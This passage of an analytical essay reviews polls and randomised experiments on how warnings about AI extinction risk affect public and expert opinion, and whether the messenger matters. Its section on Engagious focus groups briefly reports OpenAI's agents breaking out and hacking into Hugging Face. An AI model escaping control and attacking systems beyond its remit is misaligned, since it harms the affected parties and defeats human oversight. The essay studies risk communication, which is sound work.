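*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the result in the last row partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event tend to be worried already.

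The same worry applies, in a milder form, to the researchers. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that just 20% of the people who didn't reply would have given at least 10%. The share among all invited researchers would then be

0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 20% = 23.1%

which is less than half the published share. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a bias is probably small. Her team hid the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders, and a rival survey of AI researchers got a response rate of only 4%. She also points out that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey reached the end. That is a good answer to the suspicion that sceptics gave up halfway, but it reveals nothing about people who never started. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those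 companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names.

Experts also disagree about which danger matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. When the experts named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

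A newer but much smaller survey shows a similar split. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Nearly two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. Almost 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems.

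This disagreement limits what a messenger can credibly claim. One of Belfield's conditions for expert influence is appearing more united than one's rivals, and a legislator who wants a reassuring expert can easily find one. A campaigner who says that experts agree on the danger may lose that legislator's trust, because a quick search would disprove the claim. It is less dramatic but accurate to say that about half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance. Researchers who disagree about the probability can still agree about what to do, since someone who estimates 5% and someone who estimates 25% may both want safety tests.

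### Why a trusted source may not persuade

The group that people trust most in a poll may not be the best one to deliver a warning, because trust only matters among people who hear the message. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey put university researchers among the sources they trusted most, but got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Suppose half the public trusts a professor who reaches 2% of it, and a fifth trusts a YouTuber who reaches 30%. If trust and reach are independent, 1% of the public both hears and trusts the professor, while 6% both hears and trusts the YouTuber.

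People can also trust a source without agreeing with it on a particular question. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by their general confidence in science and scientists. Support for AI research rose from 50.2% in the least confident group to 74.9% in the most confident. The share who saw a high risk for society hardly differed, at 52.9% in the least confident group and 48.4% in the most confident. Confidence in scientists seems to have increased support for research but had little effect on concern.

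A warning may also change few minds, even from a perfectly trusted speaker, if most of the audience already agrees that AI could be dangerous. It might still lead people to rank the issue higher among their concerns. Polls usually measure trust in a category, such as "AI researchers at universities", whereas an audience hears a particular person with a face, an accent and an employer. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, sources differed hugely in rated trustworthiness but much less in how much they persuaded people.

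People can change how they use AI without changing how much they say they trust it. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Trust in AI-generated information was largely unchanged, and in 2026 only 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time.

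## What experiments show about arguments, themes and tone

Unlike polls, randomised experiments can show whether warnings make people worry. Experiments on AI risk have mostly varied the message's argument, the harm it puts first, or its tone, though some have varied the speaker.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is critics' claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar criticism from a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

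Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody could take part twice. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

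Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
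| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so the p-values need adjusting. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would be expected to pass a 5% threshold by chance.

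The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Distraction would have lowered the ratings of immediate harms, but six of those seven estimates rose. Only one of the rises is clearly more than chance. The seventh estimate was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% range from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. The June data are therefore consistent with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as May's. Half of the May sample was British, so responses might also differ between the two countries.

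A rating scale is a weak test of whether concern about extinction distracts people from other AI risks, because participants can give every risk a ten. Attention is more limited, since someone who reads about extinction for an hour has one hour less for facial recognition, however they rate the two in a survey. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article focuses on the ratings.

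Critics who warn of distraction are often also talking about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a critic who makes the institutional claim has to show that an effect such as a rise in investment occurred, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. No headline experiment can establish any of this, since a minister's diary or a foundation's budget could change even if the public's worries did not.

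### Counterarguments and answer boxes

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a colleague tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

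In the first round, twenty-one people lowered their probability, seven raised it and twelve left it unchanged. This was puzzling because many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. The researchers came to suspect that the counterarguments listed under each argument had lowered people's probabilities. When they removed these in the second and fourth rounds, probabilities rose overall. However, they had not randomly assigned people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the rise.

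*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build or select highly competent AIs, which will gain the power to pursue goals at odds with human welfare. It also lists counterarguments, including that AI may not tend to have bad goals, and that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not destroyed humanity. An entrant in the 2022 arguments competition had used the comparison with corporations as a reason for alarm.

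In most experiments people read a warning without a rebuttal, whereas viewers of a television debate hear one within a minute. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, to see whether the effect reversed again or settled near zero. Until somebody tries this, the best guess is that experiments with one-sided messages overstate the effect those messages would have in a public argument.

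Even without counterarguments, the effects in the 500-person round were small. About 100 participants (20%) raised their probability, 75 (15%) lowered it and the other 65% left it unchanged, with an average rise of about 1.3 points. If each of the 175 who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time.

The way participants entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People using buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read any argument. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers seem acceptable. The average starting probability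 was 24% and the median 11%, but a different answer format could have produced quite different figures from the same public. This is a reason for caution about any poll that reports the public's estimate of the probability of extinction.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants ranked it third for being "compelling", although it came third from last at raising their probability estimates. How compelling people found a message was a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. They may have rated the dummy highly simply because they agreed that AI will make a lot of music.

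The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst at raising participants' probability estimates. Participants were told that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A commenter pointed out that many participants had just given estimates above 5%, so the experts' figure may have reassured them. The most effective arguments described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. They did better than arguments that described AI as a rival species. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so this order could easily change in another sample.

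### Fear, hope and support for regulation

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles that differed in tone. All three said that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article discussed only the risks, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

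The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have reduced its effect.

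Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. Readers of the hopeful article were the most supportive, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. An automatic summary on the EA Forum overstated her finding by saying that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

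Roniger's further analysis suggests why the hopeful article did no worse than the fearful one. Participants who felt more afraid were more supportive of regulation, but so were those who thought regulation would work and those who found the article credible, and the hopeful article did better on both of the latter measures. This is plausible, since someone who believes disaster is coming and that no law can stop it has little reason to want a law. But this evidence is weaker than the comparison between articles, because she randomly assigned the articles but not people's feelings or their confidence in regulation.

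The fearful article, however, produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. Both the fearful and hopeful articles slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about AI risk. In a later comment, Roniger said that Republicans already saw higher risks from AI but supported regulation less. Campaigners who frighten them further might therefore be trying to change the wrong belief.

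Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful article differed from the fearful one in its facts as well as its tone. News that researchers are making progress might increase support for regulation even when written in a neutral tone.

In a larger American experiment from May 2024, about 3,000 people read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or risks, or only a short definition of AI. The risk article covered familiar harms: students who never learn to write, errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance. It lowered readers' expectations of what AI will do to jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21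 points, and the benefits article did not detectably reduce it.

The effect on opinions about regulation was thus much smaller than the effect on opinions about AI, as one would expect if many people want rules whether or not they have just read something alarming. The risk article also lowered readers' confidence in science by 0.22 points, so scientists who successfully warn people about AI could lose some of the trust they rely on.

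The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article to read, finished with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If impatient people think differently about AI, part of the gap between readers and the control group comes from removing them only from the article groups. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because both groups were screened in the same way.

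### Experts who read a warning

Members of the public may change their views because they have never thought much about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar test on 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He randomly assigned each person to read an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on technological dangers by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

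Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. Readers liked Russell's excerpt best. Some harshly criticized what they had read, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field's experiment was too small to establish that experts are immovable. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to these statements typically had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so if Field had only compared two groups of 22 after the reading, a difference would have needed to be about 0.7 points to stand out from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but probably not sensitive enough to detect a shift as small as the 0.28 that Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of people. Answers to one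 important statement also had limited room to move, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety worried less, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (correlation −0.23). The correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation, and the causation could run the other way, because people who find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it. The reading test hardly bears on Field's suggestion, since people learn little from a five-minute excerpt.

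### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues, who had found few people searching online for "AI extinction", asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the most and the least compelling of the four. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The number of times each message appeared was about

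1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 = 3,543

Suppose, with invented counts, that respondents picked one message as best 600 times and as worst 1,200 times. Its simple score is

(600 − 1,200) / 3,543 = −0.17

Someone choosing at random would pick each message as best about a quarter of the times it appeared and as worst equally often, giving it a score of zero. Unlike a rating scale, the method prevents respondents from calling everything important. But every screen produces exactly one best and one worst, so the 18 scores have to average about zero. One message would finish first and another last even if all 18 were superb or all were useless. A score of −0.17 means that people preferred the other messages, but it does not show whether this one changed anybody's mind or put anyone off.

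Messages about jobs did best overall, those about children did nearly as well, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics".

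Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average considerably. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one line: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have raised the extinction theme's average, though probably not to the top, because that theme did consistently badly across groups.

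Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations. Besides people's defences against reminders of death, they point out that most people underestimate exponential growth, and so how fast self-improving AI might advance. People also remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and a parent can more easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced. Many people already worry about work, so a message about jobs links AI to a problem they rank high. In a survey of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

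The researchers admit that they inferred these mechanisms from other subjects, and the explanation about death fits poorly with Roniger's results. Her fearful article raised perceived risk and support for a pause more than the others did, but it should have backfired if reminders of death made most readers dismiss the message. People may still avoid such an article outside an experiment, where they can choose what to read.

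Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead people to act politically. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore choose a jobs message as the most compelling and respond by enrolling in a course rather than writing to a senator.

### Studies without a control group

Some earlier studies reported much larger effects. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch participants in ten surveys of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before to 20.3% after, and videos had a greater effect than articles.

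That rise of 6.8 points is about five times the rise in AI Impacts' main round. The materials may have been better, since a video can do more than a paragraph. But everyone in Georgiadis's study received a warning, so the study can't show what their second answers would have been without one. Participants who watch a film about AI destroying humanity and then see the same question again can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Randomly assigning some participants to a different film would have helped separate the effect of that guess from a real change of mind.

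She also counted the share of people whose awareness had increased, which averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys. People counted as more aware if they named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. Similarly, for the percentages, she counted any rise as an effect and any fall as no effect. Under that rule, the arguments in AI Impacts' main round would be counted as working on 20% of people, and the 15% who moved the other way would be left out. The average change of 6.8 points avoids this flaw because it includes people whose percentages fell.

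Wilson reports a similar result from a pilot study. After reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say the same after reading about something else. Georgiadis did not check how long her effect lasted, although she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

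### Raising concern and moving people to act

Extinction messages raised concern in the studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Roniger but came last in the best–worst test. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose 2% of people write to their representative without reading a message, 4% do so after reading about extinction, and 7% after reading about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message doubles the number of letters, while a best–worst test would probably rank it below the jobs message. In this example, a campaign that could afford only one advertisement would do better with the jobs message, even though the extinction message also works.

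Averages can also hide a message that strongly moves a few people. Roniger's fearful article raised the share of people giving the highest risk rating by seven percentage points. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that members of the AI safety community, who were moved by early warnings of mortal danger, seem unusual. An extinction message might therefore recruit a few committed activists but do badly with everyone else. A movement needs both committed activists and wider support, and the best–worst scores were not designed to detect strong effects on a small group.

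The choice of theme may also affect what people demand. Parents angry about chatbots might be satisfied with age limits, which would do nothing about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help against larger dangers. But they concede that such campaigns could win only parental controls and content warnings.

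A message can also combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages on AI risk. Engagious found one story that worked with all four groups. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described OpenAI's agents breaking out and hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. The best–worst test could not have shown this, because it compared themes with each other instead of testing them in sequence. But focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the story in different orders, so the order may matter less than the news about Hugging Face, which nobody could have used a year earlier.

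Almost none of this evidence records behaviour. One outcome Hoes and Gilardi measured, signing a petition for responsible AI development, is closer to action than a rating is, but their article reports no result for it.

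## What is known about the effect of who speaks

To test whether the speaker matters, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change the name attached to them. Hovland and Weiss did this with Yale history students, who first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. Five days later, one of the experimenters came as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles. Each article had one version arguing for its claim and another arguing against it, both based on much the same facts, with the author's name at the end. The students gave their opinions immediately after reading and again four weeks later, when they weren't expecting to be asked.

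The effect of the name varied greatly by topic. The table shows the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article. Its four-week figures are the sum of the two changes that Hovland and Weiss report.

| Topic | Trusted, at once | Distrusted, at once | Trusted, after four weeks | Distrusted, after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 20.0% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
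| Steel shortage | 22.9% | −3.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 16.7% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| All topics | 23.0% | 6.6% | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Most of the initial gap comes from the topics of atomic submarines and steel. On cinemas, a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Each topic's figure rests on only 25 to 36 students, so the ranking of topics could easily be due to chance. But it would make sense if people relied on Oppenheimer about atomic submarines and on their own judgment about cinemas, and superintelligence is more like the submarine topic.

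The names made no detectable difference to what the students learned. They answered 84.0% of the factual questions correctly under trusted names and 81.5% under distrusted ones, so they understood *Pravda* but didn't believe it. Because the experiment had no unsigned articles, it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so, though Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. If they were right, a campaign gains more by dropping a distrusted spokesman than by recruiting a Nobel laureate.

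### How the advantage fades

After four weeks, the trusted sources were no longer more persuasive than the distrusted ones. Agreement with the distrusted sources had risen, a delayed increase that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students remembered the content but stopped connecting it with its author, though more than half could still name the author when asked.

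The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the persuasiveness of a message from a doubtful source. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". When Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies, the average rise was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the audience to about the 53rd percentile. The rise was larger when the arguments were strong, when people had the ability or the motivation to think about them, and when they learned about the doubtful source only after reading.

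That last condition seldom holds outside a laboratory, because people usually know who is speaking before they hear the message. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that the topic brings the speaker to mind. Anyone who has read Yudkowsky surely associates him with extinction in this way, so his critics probably won't forget where they heard the argument.

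The benefit of a trusted messenger can fade quickly. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 54 data sets in which researchers had measured attitudes at least twice, on average about two weeks apart. According to theories of persuasion, people rely on a source's credibility when they can't or don't want to think through the message. Kumkale and colleagues found this pattern only among people who had no prior opinion and could not form one from the message, and among them the effect decayed rapidly.

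In early 2023 many people had no opinion about superintelligence and no way to work one out themselves. Hinton's name should have swayed these people most, and its effect on them should have faded soonest. Someone who has since formed a view from AI at work, or from an electricity bill, relies less on his name. The pooled studies differ from this case, however. Many concerned invented products or obscure foreign disputes, and three-quarters had little bearing on the participants' own lives. A legislator whose staff mention Hinton every week also gets reminders that the students in those studies never had.

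### Advocacy and personal conduct

Climate scientists have long worried that they will lose credibility if they advocate a policy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this by randomly assigning Americans to read one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from reporting a finding to endorsing a specific policy. Readers found him about equally credible in five of the six, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations. Readers' trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ detectably between the statements.

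The speaker's personal conduct had a larger effect. In two randomised online surveys, Attari and colleagues (2016) described a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport, and varied what participants read about the researcher's own carbon footprint. A large footprint greatly reduced the researcher's credibility and made participants less willing to follow the advice. This held whether or not participants thought climate change was important.

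By analogy, an AI researcher could probably call for safety tests without losing much credibility, but calling for a worldwide halt would be riskier with audiences who dislike the idea. The head of an AI company who warns that AI could cause extinction but keeps building it resembles the climate researcher who keeps flying. The analogy is imperfect because the executive can say he builds the technology to make it safer, and no one makes a similar claim about flying.

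### A scientist or a journalist

The largest experiment to vary both the content and the source of a message about AI concerned electricity. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or no text. Two texts said AI could sharply cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI's own demand could rival that of whole countries. In each pair, one text cited scientists and the other the news.

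Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing gave an average of 8.5.

| Text | Citing scientists | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the content made a difference of about 50 points, compared with at most two for changing the source. The negative text mentioned only energy and the climate, but it also lowered people's expectations for AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points.

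The source made a detectable difference to one outcome, the choice of a refrigerator. The positive text moved people about nine points further towards an AI-enabled model when it cited scientists (p = 0.036). This result is best ignored, because Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes. If they compared the two sources on each outcome for both the positive and negative texts, chance alone would produce one or two results that strong.

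This is good evidence that swapping one respectable label for another has little effect, but much weaker evidence that the speaker doesn't matter. The two versions differed by only a few words and a link, "a recent scientific study" in one and "a recent news article" in the other, and the news article was itself about research. Neither text showed a face or gave a famous name, and neither cited a source that most readers despise, whereas Hovland and Weiss had compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*. Brodeur and colleagues also chose their group sizes to detect differences of a fifth of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

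They cite an earlier study of household heating by Hafner and colleagues that used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. In that study too, the framing of the message had a substantial effect and the messenger had no effect.

### Three executives and one incident

The closest thing to a test of named messengers on catastrophic AI risk comes from dial tests by the firm Engagious, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned of it and ran companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A story that Engagious told in several stages worked with both groups.

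For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

An incident may well persuade better than an executive, but this comparison can't establish that, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have weakened that objection, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious did not assign participants to scripts at random, and two or three weeks of news separated the rounds. It gives neither the size of the groups nor the dial scores.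 Focus groups usually have about eight to ten members, so "conservatives" in one round could mean fewer than twenty people.

The finding about party is even less certain. Conservatives may distrust these three executives, technology companies generally, or any argument that rests on authority. A script that quoted a general or a bishop would have helped separate these explanations.

Engagious does not name its client in the summary, and the client remains unknown. The firm tests messages for trade associations and advocacy groups, according to *Rich Thau*, NAR NXT's conference biography of its president. The client probably favoured regulation, since the summary calls the optimistic script the "opposition" one. Engagious found that script full of weak arguments but does not say who wrote it. A client opposed to regulation might have paid for a better one.

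In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the messengers look less important than either script suggests. If the result holds more widely, a campaign for those measures doesn't need a messenger who can make people believe AI could cause extinction.

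### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given people the same warning about extinction from AI under randomly assigned names. Field came closest when he assigned AI experts to read texts by Russell, Joy and Aschenbrenner, but each author made a different argument. A reader who preferred Russell's excerpt may have respected Russell or may have liked what he wrote.

The experiment would be easy to run without deceiving anyone, because Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. One group could read it under Hinton's name and another under Altman's. Further groups could read it under a less famous signatory's name or with no name, which would provide the baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

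It would need a lot of people. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The number rises with the square of the precision, so a difference of 0.1 requires about

4 × 394 = 1,576

people per group, or nearly 8,000 for five versions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their headlines. The cost is therefore no great obstacle, and it is strange that a movement which argues so much about its spokesmen has not paid for the test.

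### What a warning is worth as evidence

Experiments show how far people do change their minds. How far they should is a separate question, and probability theory gives a simple answer. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. When somebody gives a warning,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a speaker would give a warning if the danger were serious, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not serious. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 19. A warning with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%, while one with a ratio of 1.2 raises them to 1.2 to 19, or about 6%.

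Expertise and trustworthiness both affect the ratio of how often a speaker warns when a danger is serious to how often they warn when it is harmless. A speaker who can't tell the two apart will warn equally often in either case, even if sincere, and so will a speaker who profits from warning. Both have a ratio near 1.

**Executives.** Company heads have reasons to warn about AI that are unrelated to the danger. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that talk of AI's power and danger makes it seem that only a handful of firms can develop it safely. Such talk appeals to investors but frightens customers. A warning will therefore sound like advertising to listeners who think of the investors, and more like an admission against the company's interest to those who think of the customers.

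In an invented example for the first listener, the executive would warn with a probability of 90% if the danger were serious and 75% if it were not. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so a warning would be only weak evidence of serious danger. Silence would be more informative than a warning. The executive would stay silent 10% of the time if the danger were serious and 25% of the time if it were not, a ratio of 0.4. Silence would therefore lower the listener's probability of serious danger from 5% to about 2%.

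People can also accept an executive's warning without wanting him in charge. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents accepted Musk's warnings about AI, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. The likelihood ratio covers only whether people believe the warning. Whether they trust him to manage the risk has more to do with policy, since a voter who believes Musk about the danger may want rules that he had no part in writing. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9% thought they were mainly for the public's protection.

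In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted at length, Amodei denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main reason the public views AI negatively. He blames a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which ordinary people expect companies, governments and the technology industry to find new ways to cheat them. This explanation clears him of blame, but it fits the survey evidence fairly well. It also implies that people will distrust executives' reassurances as much as their warnings. Amodei accepts this, and he thinks most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

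**People who resign.** A warning should have a higher ratio when the speaker gives something up to make it, because fewer people would do that for a danger they didn't believe in. Suppose a researcher would resign and speak out with a probability of 20% if the danger were serious and 5% if it were not. The ratio is then 4. Resigning is evidence that the researcher is sincere, but they could still be wrong about the danger.

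Listeners also have to consider why else the person might have left. Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google, an age at which many people are retiring, so giving up the job was perhaps a modest sacrifice. Turning against the consequences of his life's work was probably a larger one. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, left that company in May 2024, some months after its board had dismissed Altman and taken him back. According to Fortune (2026), much of the public saw the whole affair as an internal corporate story. People might resign over a quarrel with their boss even if the company were safe, so this alternative explanation pulls the ratio towards 1.

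There is a subtler problem with resignations that listeners learn about from the news. Imagine 5,000 employees, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving with a public warning even if the danger is slight. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

If the danger is serious and each employee is four times as likely to resign in alarm, the chance that at least one will is practically 100%. News that somebody has resigned is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is slight, while a warning from one particular researcher, chosen in advance, would be four times as likely. A listener learns much more from the number of resignations, which in this example would be about five if the danger were slight and about twenty if it were serious.

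Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could end humanity. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was a low-level employee who had been there for four months, and his warning got 142 million views on X alone. Few people could have predicted that he would attract so much attention. He had far less standing than Hinton but seems to have drawn a far larger response, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that credentials decide how a warning spreads.

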